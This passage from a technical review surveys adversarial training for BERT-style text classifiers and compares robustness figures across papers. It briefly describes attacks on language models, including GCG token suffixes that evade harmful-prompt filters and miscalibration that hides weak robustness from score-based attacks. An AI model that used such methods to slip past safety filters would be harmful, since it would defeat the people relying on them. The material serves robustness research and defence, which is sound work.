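Wrong labels may also lower clean accuracy. In their 2022 study, Altinisik and colleagues also trained BERT on reviews with swapped words. With A2T's swaps, clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.6% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 83.6% on MR. When they instead used reviews translated into another language and back, which are more likely to keep their meaning, clean accuracy stayed within about a third of a point of that from ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the drop to swaps that changed a review's meaning but not its label.

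*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) gives similar evidence for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Training CLIP's text encoder on altered text made the model more robust to text attacks but much less accurate at classifying images. When the researchers used only alterations that passed a check on meaning, robustness still improved and image classification accuracy barely changed.

Both studies altered real text, so they show that wrong labels can do this kind of damage, but not that wrong labels did so in FreeLB++. In the runs with ε = 1, the total length of the perturbation was less than 1. Spread over a whole news item, it would seldom move a token more than halfway to another token. If the small drop in clean accuracy in those runs was real, wrong labels are an unlikely cause. They are a more plausible cause of damage when perturbations are much longer, since Formento and colleagues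 found that many large steps turn tokens into unrelated words.

The number of steps also changes how much FreeLB trains on nearly clean sentences, which have only random noise added. They make up half of its training with two steps and one thirtieth with 30. The smaller share could reduce clean accuracy even if every label stayed correct. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because PGD never trains on these sentences and its clean accuracy also peaked at 5 steps.

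### FreeLB++ and other defences

The main comparison covers more kinds of defence. Data augmentation attacks the model and adds the resulting altered texts to the training set. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of each text and average the scores, with SAFER swapping words and RanMASK hiding them.

| Training | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
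|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

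FreeLB++ had the best accuracy on both datasets under TextFooler and TextBugger. On AG News, it beat the next best defence against TextFooler by 13 points. Its lead was narrower on IMDB, where SAFER came within 6 points under TextFooler and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues tested SAFER without the attackers' list of synonyms, although using that list improved its results in a separate test.

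The exception is BERT-Attack on AG News, where FreeLB scored 43.9% and FreeLB++ 41.8%. The gap is within the margin of error, but larger perturbations clearly did not bring anything close to the 20-point improvement seen under TextFooler. FreeLB also did no better against BERT-Attack at larger radii in the radius experiment. On IMDB, however, FreeLB++ nearly doubled FreeLB's accuracy under the same attack. This makes it less likely that the AG News result arises because BERT-Attack's replacements, which only have to fit the context, are too far from the original words for the training to cover.

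Li and colleagues chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ on each dataset using separate development data. They used the original papers' settings for the other defences, so part of FreeLB++'s lead may come from better tuning.

### Results on other models and datasets

In their 2024 paper, Altinisik and colleagues include FreeLB++ in a comparison under the same attack settings. Its results for BERT on AG News and IMDB under TextFooler and BERT-Attack match the 2021 figures to the decimal, so they are probably copied and do not count as a replication. The results for RoBERTa and for Yelp reviews are new:

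| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, FreeLB++ | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, FreeLB++ | BERT-Attack, ordinary | BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 97.0% | 95.6% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | 97.9% | 97.0% | 14.9% | 46.0% | 9.0% | 35.2% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.7% | 95.6% | 23.9% | 49.8% | 37.1% | 56.6% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 94.3% | 2.1% | 14.6% | 0.6% | 6.1% |

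FreeLB++ improved RoBERTa's accuracy under every attack, this time including BERT-Attack on AG News. But it hardly protected BERT on Yelp, and on IMDB RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 14.6%, compared with 45.3% for BERT. It also reduced both models' clean accuracy on Yelp. So a number of steps that suits one model and dataset may not suit another.

They also trained BERT-like filters to detect harmful prompts and attacked them with GCG, which appends a string of tokens chosen by gradient. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, every filter trained with FreeLB++ missed every attacked prompt, as did the undefended filters. On a second dataset, the BERT filter caught 48.5% of attacked prompts with FreeLB++ and 26.4% without it. GCG adds new tokens instead of replacing existing ones with similar ones, so there is little reason to expect training on small perturbations of the existing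 tokens to protect against it.

For larger models, the evidence comes from *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, which used FreeLB as a baseline for Meta's Llama 3 8B. FreeLB ran with three rounds and radii of 0.15 to 0.6. The attacks included TextFooler, TextBugger and misspellings:

| Task | Clean, undefended | Clean, FreeLB | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, FreeLB |
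|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |

FreeLB improved clean accuracy on all four tasks, but on two of them it made the model less accurate under attack than the undefended model. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete edits in the attack. The perturbation radii may also contribute, because Zhu and colleagues chose them for RoBERTa, and the same length can be a much larger or smaller change in Llama's embedding space.

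Some of the figures are questionable. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than on clean questions, which can't happen if the attack alters the same questions and only turns right answers into wrong ones. On FEVER, FreeLB's reported accuracy and error rate under attack add up to 110%. Even if the accuracy is ten points too high, FreeLB helped on that task.

The researchers' own best system refused to answer 81% of the attacked FEVER questions and scored 89.4% on the rest. That score isn't comparable with FreeLB's 67.3%, which covers every question.

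FreeLB also helped less on unfamiliar subjects. With training on all four tasks, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.0% to 34.2% on climate science questions and from 45.0% to 45.5% on 80 aerospace questions.

### Why the same perturbations help some tasks and harm others

In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied why embedding perturbations improve clean accuracy. They fine-tuned BERT on several tasks, with ε = 0.1 throughout, and developed the CreAT method as a result. DREAM contains questions about dialogues, RACE contains reading-comprehension questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best continues a text.

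| Training | MNLI | DREAM | HellaSwag | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 63.0% | 39.4% | 65.3% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 63.8% | 36.0% | 63.0% |
| FreeLB | 85.5% | 64.1% | 39.8% | 62.8% |
| CreAT | 85.3% | 66.0% | 40.5% | 68.0% |

PGD and FreeLB raised accuracy on MNLI by about a point but lowered it on RACE by more than two. To find out why, Wu and colleagues recorded how the perturbations affected the loss early in training and how much they changed the output of BERT's encoder. The encoder is the stack of layers that produces a vector for each token before a small classifier makes the final decision.

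Wu and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations raised the loss more than random noise did on every task they measured. On MNLI and the sentiment task SST-2, the perturbations also changed the encoder's output substantially, and accuracy improved. On HellaSwag, the perturbations changed the output no more than random noise did, and accuracy fell by over three points. Wu and colleagues infer that perturbations help by training the encoder to produce stable outputs, so the encoder learns little from a perturbation that mainly affects the final classifier.

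CreAT therefore looks for perturbations that do both:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; D\big[q(y\mid X),\,p(y\mid X+\delta)\big] \;-\; \tau\,S\big[h(X),\,h(X+\delta)\big]$$

D measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label. S is the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs h with and without the perturbation, and τ sets the weight of the second term. With τ = 0, this is ordinary PGD.

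CreAT did best on DREAM, HellaSwag and RACE, but the explanation doesn't fit every result. When Wu and colleagues removed the first part of the formula, so that the perturbation only had to change the encoder's output, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.5%, lower than with ordinary training. Raising the loss evidently helps on some tasks.

The FreeLB result on HellaSwag also depends on step size. Accuracy was 36.6% with α = 0.1 and 39.8%, the figure in the table, with α = 0.001. FreeLB took at most two steps in these experiments, so the smaller step size moved the perturbation by at most 0.002, or 2% of the 0.1 radius. The better result therefore came from training that was barely adversarial, and a radius of 0.1, which is small for FreeLB, can already be too large for this task.

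Altinisik and colleagues (2022) propose that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and checked whether the words that most strongly activated certain neurons belonged to the expected category. With PGD, matches for adjectives rose from 2 of 15 words to 6 of 10, but matches for past-tense verbs fell from 5 of 5 to none. A simple model using only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 35.3% with PGD and 34.2% without it. These differences are too small and mixed to explain the better accuracy on reviews.

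FreeLB helped modestly on text designed to mislead models. When Wu and colleagues tested BERT on *Adversarial GLUE*, FreeLB raised the average score from 35.4% to 37.6%. Scores rose about 5 points on QNLI and RTE but fell 0.7 points on SST-2.

### Attacks that rely on the model's confidence

TextFooler and similar attacks measure how each change affects the model's confidence in the correct label. If the confidence hardly moves, the attack can't identify which words matter. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, exploited this with DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They multiplied the model's final scores by a large constant, which made it almost 100% confident in every prediction without changing any of its answers. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When the attacker rescaled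 the scores to sensible confidence levels before searching, accuracy returned to 17.8%.

DDi-AT, a defence adapted from image research, failed the same check, with its accuracy under TextFooler falling from 56.5% to 18.4%. PGD had not made the model much more confident than ordinary training had, so its gain probably didn't come from overconfidence. However, PGD scored only 19.9% under TextFooler and FreeLB 19.5%, about two points above ordinary training. They gained 4 to 6 points under PWWS, another word-substitution attack. On AG News, Li and colleagues found that FreeLB gained over 12 points under TextFooler, but they capped the share of words that an attack could change, while Raina and colleagues used the attacks' default settings.

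Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain after rescaling. Training on large perturbations could plausibly make a model less confident. But when the researchers lowered DeBERTa's confidence to almost exactly 50%, accuracy under TextFooler rose by only 3 points, far less than FreeLB++ gained on AG News.

The concern is greater for the best results in Altinisik and colleagues' 2024 comparison. Their method, SMAAT, kept 77.9% accuracy on Yelp under TextFooler, compared with 6.5% for ordinary BERT. But SMAAT freezes the encoder and retrains only the final classifier, so an altered review produces the same encoder output as it did before the retraining. The new classifier may draw a better boundary between positive and negative reviews, or part of the gain may come from confidence scores that mislead the attack.

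Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in their benchmark. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 31.8% when it averaged the scores of its altered copies and 78.6% when it used voting instead. Voting gives nearly all-or-nothing outputs, so the attacker can't see small changes. They therefore used averaging in their main comparison and recommended it for future tests.

Raina and colleagues also adjusted confidence during training by dividing the model's scores by 200, which forces it to separate the classes more widely. Even after the attacker rescaled the scores, ordinary training with this change kept 26.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.8% without it. The change lowered clean accuracy by one point. PGD and FreeLB produced smaller gains in the same experiments. Adding the change to FreeLB gave 25.2%, so the embedding perturbations brought no further benefit against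 this attack.

*LBA* (2026) is a word-level attack that uses only the label the model chooses, not its confidence scores, so rescaling the scores doesn't protect against it. In tests on BERT and two older kinds of network, it outperformed earlier label-only attacks when the number of queries was small or moderate. The attacks in the 2021 benchmark all relied on scores, so a model's accuracy under them is only an upper limit on its accuracy against a more capable attacker.

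## Limits on size for each word and each example

A single radius for the whole sentence sets the same limit for every text, and the gradient determines how the perturbation is divided among the words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) explains that perturbations are limited because one that moves too far is "at risk of inverting the ground-truth label". Some methods leave the direction unrestricted but set a separate limit for each word or example. Others add a penalty that keeps the model's output or internal representation close to what it was without the perturbation.

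### A stored perturbation for each token

Li and Qiu (2021), in *TAVAT*, had two objections to FreeLB. It starts every perturbation from fresh noise, although the same word may need a similar push in every sentence. Its limit also makes no distinction between important words and trivial ones. TAVAT adds two perturbations to the embeddings: δ, which works as in FreeLB, and η, which has its own rules for each token. It works like this:

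1. Before training, fill a table with one small random vector for every token in the vocabulary. For BERT-base this table is as large as the embedding table.
2. For each sentence, look up the stored vectors of its tokens and use them as the starting η. Draw a random δ.
3. Run the model on X + δ + η and add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move each token's part of η a distance α along its own gradient, then multiply it by a scaling index.
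5. If the whole of η is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Update δ as in FreeLB, with its own limit of ε.
6. After K rounds, save each token's part of η in the table and update the model's parameters.

The scaling index of a token is the norm of its perturbation divided by the largest such norm in the sentence:

$$n^{(i)} = \frac{\|\eta^{(i)}\|}{\max_j \|\eta^{(j)}\|}, \qquad \eta^{(i)} \leftarrow n^{(i)}\left(\eta^{(i)} + \alpha\,\frac{g^{(i)}}{\|g^{(i)}\|}\right)$$

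Suppose a sentence has three words whose stored perturbations have norms of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Their scaling indices are 1, 0.33 and 0.17. Take α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and suppose that each step points the same way as the stored perturbation and so lengthens it by the full 0.1:

| Stored norm | After the step | After scaling | After projection | Projection without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.295 | 0.254 |
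| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.127 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.095 |

Scaling raises the first word's share of the squared length from 72% to 97%. The second word ends with half the perturbation it started with, although its step was as long as the first word's. TAVAT then saves these vectors, so the next time the three words occur, their starting perturbations differ even more in size.

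TAVAT's perturbations can be considerably larger than FreeLB's at the same settings. FreeLB restarts its perturbations after two or three steps, which keeps them short, whereas TAVAT stores each token's perturbation in a table, so it can keep growing from one sentence to the next until its length reaches the radius. TAVAT also limits δ and η to ε separately, so their sum can be up to 2ε long.

*Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) also stores a perturbation for each word but keeps separate tables for passages and questions.

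### Most room for the words that matter most

Li and Qiu say they want to give tokens with larger gradients a larger bound. However, step 4 of their published algorithm divides each token's gradient by its norm, so a token with a tiny gradient moves as far as any other before scaling. A token builds up a large perturbation if its gradient points in the same direction from sentence to sentence. In movie reviews, such tokens probably include words like "good", which usually affect the label in the same direction.

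A rule for preserving the label would do the opposite. "Movie" can move a long way towards "film", or even "book", without changing whether a review is positive, but "good" can't move far towards "bad". But TextFooler picks the words that most affect the prediction, so a model needs the most training around those words to withstand it. Tight limits on them would help preserve the label, but training would then leave out much of what an attacker does.

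The radius determines which of these considerations matters more. Li and Qiu used FreeLB's settings. If those include the published radius of 0.6 for SST-2, η alone can move one word by at most 0.6. This is probably less than half the distance from that word to a typical other token in BERT, but it may be enough to move the word past the midpoint to a close antonym, especially with δ added.

The improvement in clean accuracy may have little to do with word meaning. Li and Qiu got an RTE score of 73.5 when the table included only BERT's special tokens, such as those that open the input and separate two sentences. The score was 73.0 with only ordinary tokens and 74.0 with both.

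### Better accuracy without better resistance

On the GLUE development sets, TAVAT beat FreeLB by the widest margins on tasks with little training data:

| Training of BERT-base | RTE | CoLA | MRPC | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5 | 54.7 | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| FreeLB | 70.0 | 58.9 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| TAVAT | 74.0 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 85.7 |

Both new parts of TAVAT contributed. On RTE, it scored 73.0 with only the scaling and 72.5 with only the stored perturbations. Reusing the dropout mask had provided a large part of FreeLB's gain in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Li and Qiu ran FreeLB without reusing it, but TAVAT didn't reuse the mask either.

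TAVAT's lead over FreeLB is much smaller on GLUE's hidden test sets. TAVAT scored 71.0 on RTE against 70.1 for FreeLB, and 55.9 on CoLA against 54.5. Averaged over eight tasks, ordinary BERT scored 80.0, FreeLB 81.2 and TAVAT 81.5, so FreeLB had already achieved most of the improvement over BERT.

One of Li and Qiu's experiments suggests that TAVAT's gains may not depend on training against perturbations. Li and Qiu added the finished table of perturbations to BERT's embeddings and then fine-tuned the model as usual. The RTE score rose from 63.5 to 72.0, and even a table from a different task raised it to 69.0 or 70.0. It is surprising that a fixed shift of each token recovers most of the gain, since such a shift is not a worst case for any particular sentence.

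The baseline may explain part of the jump from 63.5. Li and Qiu's scores for ordinary BERT match those in *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), a paper on another fine-tuning method, to the decimal on all eight tasks. Li and Qiu probably took their scores from that paper, in which case the jump also includes any difference between the two training setups. The comparison with FreeLB doesn't have this problem.

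TAVAT was no more robust than FreeLB, despite its higher accuracy. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, TAVAT classified 31.0% of AG News items correctly under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for FreeLB. It was about one point ahead under the other two attacks, but on IMDB it was behind under all three, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. Nearly all of these gaps are within the margin of error. Linyang Li worked on both TAVAT and the benchmark, so a careless reimplementation of TAVAT probably doesn't explain the results.

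Li and Qiu's own test on IMDB is slightly more favourable to TAVAT. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 15.8%, against 13.6% for ordinary BERT, and the attack had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. In that test they compared TAVAT only with ordinary training, and the clean accuracy they give, 98.9%, conflicts with the 95.7% they report elsewhere for the same dataset.

### SMART's penalty on changed predictions

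Altinisik and colleagues divide training with embedding perturbations into methods that minimise the worst-case loss, as FreeLB and TAVAT do, and methods that penalise the gap between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. SMART penalises the gap. It adds a smoothness term to the ordinary loss:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{X}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(X+\delta)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(X)\big)$$

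The sum runs over the m training examples, and λ is 1, 3 or 5. As in Miyato and colleagues' virtual adversarial training, the perturbed part of the loss doesn't use the label. A large perturbation can still do harm, because a model that must keep the same prediction as the embedding of "good" moves to that of "bad" makes the same mistake as one trained on the wrong label.

SMART's radius makes it practically impossible for a perturbation to move one token onto another. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.00001 for each number in the embedding. With 768 numbers per token, a token can move by at most 0.00028 and a sentence of 20 tokens by at most 0.0012, less than a hundredth of FreeLB's radius of 0.15. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between tokens in BERT-tiny in the same norm, and even the closest two are 3,000 times as far apart as SMART's radius. SMART's single ascent step has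 a nominal size of 0.001, a hundred times the radius, so the projection cuts most entries back to plus or minus ε.

It isn't obvious how such small perturbations could affect training much. Near X, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so a perturbation 100 times shorter produces a penalty about 10,000 times smaller, and a λ of 5 offsets little of that reduction. Dropout may contribute. If the two passes switch off different units, their predictions differ even without a perturbation, and penalizing the difference would still encourage steadier predictions.

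SMART also has a second penalty, on how far the model's predictions move from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This "proximal" term discourages abrupt updates and involves no perturbation. Jiang and colleagues removed each term in turn:

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 63.5 | 89.0 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.3 |
| Without the smoothness term | 84.8 | 70.8 | 90.8 |
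| Without the proximal term | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.2 |

The smoothness term accounts for most of the gain on MNLI. On RTE, either term alone achieves nearly the full gain of almost eight points, so that gain is not good evidence that adversarial perturbations in particular help.

With RoBERTa, SMART scored 92.0 on RTE and 91.1 on MNLI, while FreeLB scored 88.1 and 90.6. FreeLB was slightly ahead on CoLA and QQP. Jiang and colleagues took the FreeLB scores from Zhu and colleagues' paper, so the training setups may differ. Jiang and colleagues also sorted MNLI examples by how much five annotators agreed on the label, and found that SMART helped most where agreement was low.

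### InfoBERT and the choice of words to rely on

TAVAT allows the largest perturbations to words that strongly affect the answer, while *InfoBERT* makes the answer depend less on those words. *InfoBERT* calculates each word's gradient once and ranks the words by its size. For inference tasks, it excludes the top tenth as easy targets for an attacker and the bottom half as uninformative. It then trains the model to base its representation of the sentence on the remaining words, called anchored features. In a sentence about two women with poker chips who "are playing cards", these included "two" and "playing".

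The full objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big[\,I(V;y)\;-\;\beta n\sum_{t} I(w_t;v_t)\;+\;\gamma\sum_{t\ \text{anchored}} I(v_t;s)\Big]$$

The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much you learn about B from knowing A. The label is y, n is the number of words, wₜ is a word, vₜ is its vector, V is all the word vectors, and s is the vector for the whole sentence. The weights β and γ set the strength of the two penalties. The first term is ordinary training, and the third ties the sentence vector to the anchored words.

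The middle term reduces how much information each vector carries about its exact word, so that swapping a word changes less. In the version used for the main experiments, this penalty falls as the vectors of different words move closer together. The penalty doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so only the first term keeps "good" and "bad" apart.

These penalties work with or without embedding perturbations. For the version with them, the researchers ran FreeLB with three steps and a radius of 0.2 or 0.3. They tested RoBERTa-large on ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa:

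| Training | No ANLI examples in training | With ANLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| FreeLB | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| SMART | – | 57.1% |
| InfoBERT | 36.2% | 57.3% |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 36.2% | 58.3% |

With three possible labels, the scores in the middle column are barely above guessing. When the training data included ANLI examples, InfoBERT did better than FreeLB even without perturbations. It also took a third to a half less training time, because it needs only one gradient calculation to choose its words.

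On SNLI texts that TextFooler had altered to fool ordinary BERT, the ordinary model scored 0%, FreeLB 46.6%, and InfoBERT with FreeLB 50.8%. But TextFooler did not attack the other two models directly in this test. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which attacks each model directly, InfoBERT scored 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News, almost the same as FreeLB. On IMDB it scored 19.2%, ten points below FreeLB, and lost a point of clean accuracy.

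Some of the altered texts also raise doubts about what the scores measure. In one example that the paper lists as valid, the premise is "A young boy is playing in the sandy water", and the conclusion changes from "There is a boy in the water" to "There is a man in the water". The model's answer switched from "implies" to "contradicts", which counts as an error, although a reader could well agree with the new answer.

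### Contrastive adversarial training

*Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP* (Rim, Heo and Choi, 2021) combines embedding perturbations with a contrastive loss, which pulls two representations together while pushing others away. The method, ATCL, perturbs a single word in each sentence, with a radius of 0.03. It must be a whole word, because numbers, symbols and word fragments have no clear meaning to preserve.

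Let h be the model's representation of that word just before the final layer, and h′ the representation after the perturbation. The loss compares their similarity with the similarity between h and n other representations from the same batch, called negatives:

$$L_{\text{cont}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(h,h')/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\cos(h,h_j)/\tau\big)}$$

With τ = 0.07, raising the cosine similarity between h and h′ by 0.07 lowers the contrastive loss by 1. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the loss on the perturbed sentence plus 0.1 times the contrastive loss.

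Rim and colleagues tested ATCL on predicting the next word. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability:

| Training | Penn Treebank | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.13 | 22.42 |
| Perturbation only | 36.46 | 21.67 |
| ATCL, 5 negatives | 32.89 | 22.59 |
| ATCL, 10 negatives | 29.08 | 21.67 |
| ATCL, 20 negatives | 36.85 | 20.61 |

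Twenty negatives gave the best result on WikiText-103 and the worst on Penn Treebank, a much smaller dataset. Rim and colleagues think this is because Penn Treebank has fewer different words per batch, which makes unhelpful negatives more likely. The gains depend on tuning the number of negatives for each dataset. In translation between English and German or French, ATCL usually beat ordinary training by about one BLEU point or less, and from French to English the perturbation alone did better than ATCL.

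The contrastive loss may also make the representations reflect meaning better. After training with the perturbation alone, the nearest neighbours of "hate" included "loving" and "embrace". With ATCL they were "dirty", "poison", "regret" and "shame". But Rim and colleagues show neighbours for only three words, and the loss uses random negatives, so it doesn't specifically separate opposites. They tested robustness only on perturbed embeddings, with a few sample sentences, and not against attacks that alter text.

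*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trains a model to behave consistently when the same prompt is split into tokens in different ways, for example by breaking a word into unusual pieces. Splitting the prompt differently changes the embeddings a great deal but not the text, so the original answer must still be correct. The training made attacks based on unusual token splits less successful. When it penalized differences in the model's outputs, robustness and accuracy fell as the number of different prompts shrank. They seemed less sensitive to the number of prompts when the training penalized differences in internal representations instead.

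Retokenisation also shows that distance in embedding space tracks meaning poorly, since a small radius excludes different tokenisations of the same text. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about typing errors, which can split a word into different tokens and move the input far from the original. For these errors, they replace the radius with a set of actual edits.

### Radii that adapt to the input

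The simplest adaptive radius grows with the length of the text. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) scales the radius to the total number of entries, D, in a sentence's embeddings. *Adversarial training for multi-context joint entity and relation extraction* (2018) gives the rule as a formula, here with c for the constant:

$$\varepsilon = c\sqrt{D}$$

If a sentence has n tokens with d numbers each, D is nd and the radius is c√(nd). Spreading the perturbation evenly gives each token c√(nd)/√n, or c√d, regardless of sentence length. If c is about 0.02 and each word has 256 numbers, the radius is 5 for a 239-word review and 1.4 for a 20-word snippet, but the average word can move by 0.32 in both. Miyato and colleagues' fixed radius of 5 allowed 1.12 per word in the snippet.

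The radius can also scale with the embeddings. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small with ten PGD steps per batch to study how adversarial training changes a model's internals. It limited each token's perturbation to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding norm in the batch. The model can't weaken the perturbations by enlarging its embeddings, because the radius grows with them. All tokens in a batch have the same limit, so at the 10% setting, an embedding with half the average norm can move by up to 20% of its own norm.

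Different parts of an input can have different scales too. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trains a small classifier on two blocks of features, one for a piece of text alone and one for the text in context. Each block has its own radius, equal to 25% of its average absolute value over 24,665 training examples. The same method would suit any model whose inputs combine vectors of different scales, though these features are not word embeddings. The researchers perturb only the malicious examples, which trains the classifier to keep flagging an instruction after someone tries to disguise it.

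None of these rules accounts for how close an example is to having a different label. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two general methods that choose a radius for each example. Max-margin adversarial training looks for the radius that maximises the distance from the example to the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. If the model misclassifies the example, training only reduces the ordinary loss. Customized adversarial training also adjusts the label, making it less certain as the perturbation grows. This suits overlapping regions well, because a point halfway between "good" and "bad" should not be labelled 100% positive.

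### Stopping when the prediction changes

Another approach stops the search early. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) gives an algorithm, not specific to text, that checks the model's prediction before every ascent step. As long as the prediction is correct, the algorithm keeps taking steps, up to K in total. Once the prediction is wrong, it takes at most τ further steps and stops. If τ is 0 and the model misclassifies the clean example, the algorithm adds no perturbation.

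In effect, this applies perturbations only while the loss is low. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability of the correct label falls below one half, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69. The algorithm also counts the steps before the prediction changes. This count roughly indicates how far the example was from the decision boundary, and training can use it to weight examples differently.

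*Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) applies the idea to text. Its method first generates altered texts that lie close to the decision boundary without crossing it, then adds them to the training set and runs gradient-based adversarial training on the expanded set. Because the altered texts start near the boundary, the gradient search needs fewer steps. The paper reports that examples from beyond the boundary significantly reduced accuracy, which would help explain why FreeLB++ lost clean accuracy when it took too many steps.

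However, the algorithm can only stop at the model's decision boundary, which may not be where the correct label changes. If a model has not learned that "bad" makes a review negative, its prediction stays positive as "good" moves towards "bad", and the search continues past the point where it should stop.

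## Perturbations confined to real words and synonyms

A limit on a perturbation's length, even one that adapts to each example, lets it point in any direction. Other methods restrict where the perturbation can move an embedding. The loosest allow only directions towards nearby words, stricter ones keep each embedding in the region between a word and its synonyms, and the strictest replace words in the text.

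### Directions towards nearby words

Sato and colleagues build each word's perturbation from the directions to its ten nearest neighbours. If the word at position t has the embedding w⁽ᵗ⁾ and its k-th neighbour has the embedding w_k, then

$$d_k^{(t)} = \frac{w_k - w^{(t)}}{\|w_k - w^{(t)}\|}, \qquad r^{(t)} = \sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k^{(t)}\,d_k^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha^{(t)} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g^{(t)}}{\|g\|}$$

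Each d is a unit vector pointing from the word towards one neighbour, and r is the word's perturbation. The gradient g is taken with respect to the weights α, not the embeddings, so each of its entries is the slope of the loss in the direction of one neighbour. Neighbours towards which the loss rises more steeply get more weight. The method finds the neighbours again at every training step because the embeddings change during training.

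The aim was to make perturbations readable as word swaps. To turn one into text, Sato and colleagues find the word with the largest perturbation and replace it with the neighbour it points to. In one review of a "sorry movie", changing "this" to "that" was enough to switch the classifier's answer from negative to positive. They expected the restriction to cost accuracy, but it mostly didn't. These are the error rates on unaltered text:

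| Dataset | Ordinary training | Any direction | Towards neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% |
| Elec | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| RCV1 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The gap on IMDB is negligible, at 10 reviews out of 25,000. The gap on Rotten Tomatoes is larger in percentage terms but amounts to only about 17 snippets out of 1,066, and it shrinks to 14.26% against 14.12% in the virtual variant, which also trains on unlabelled text. RCV1 gives the best evidence of a real gain, with about 430 fewer errors in nearly 50,000 news texts. On DBpedia, the restricted version did worse than ordinary training.

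Pointing perturbations towards real words doesn't help much by itself. On IMDB, random directions towards the ten neighbours gave an error rate of 6.69%, barely better than the 6.74% from random noise. Using only the best neighbour gave 6.64%, which achieves a little over two fifths of the full method's improvement over ordinary training. More than half of the benefit therefore depends on using the gradient to choose a mixture of neighbours.

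### One neighbour and fewer words

*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* objects that the weights can be negative, so a word can also move away from a neighbour. A move away from "great", for example, doesn't correspond to any word substitution.

Suppose that "good" appears in a positive review and the gradient of the loss at its embedding is (3, 4). The arrow to "bad" is (1, 0) and the arrow to "great" is (0.6, −0.8). The slopes of the loss along these arrows are 3 and −1.4, so the method of Sato and colleagues gives "bad" a positive weight and "great" a negative one. The perturbation is proportional to (2.16, 1.12), the sum of a step towards "bad" and a step away from "great".

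The paper's alternative is sparse projected gradient descent (SPGD):

1. Compute a perturbation for each word from the gradient, with no limit on its direction.
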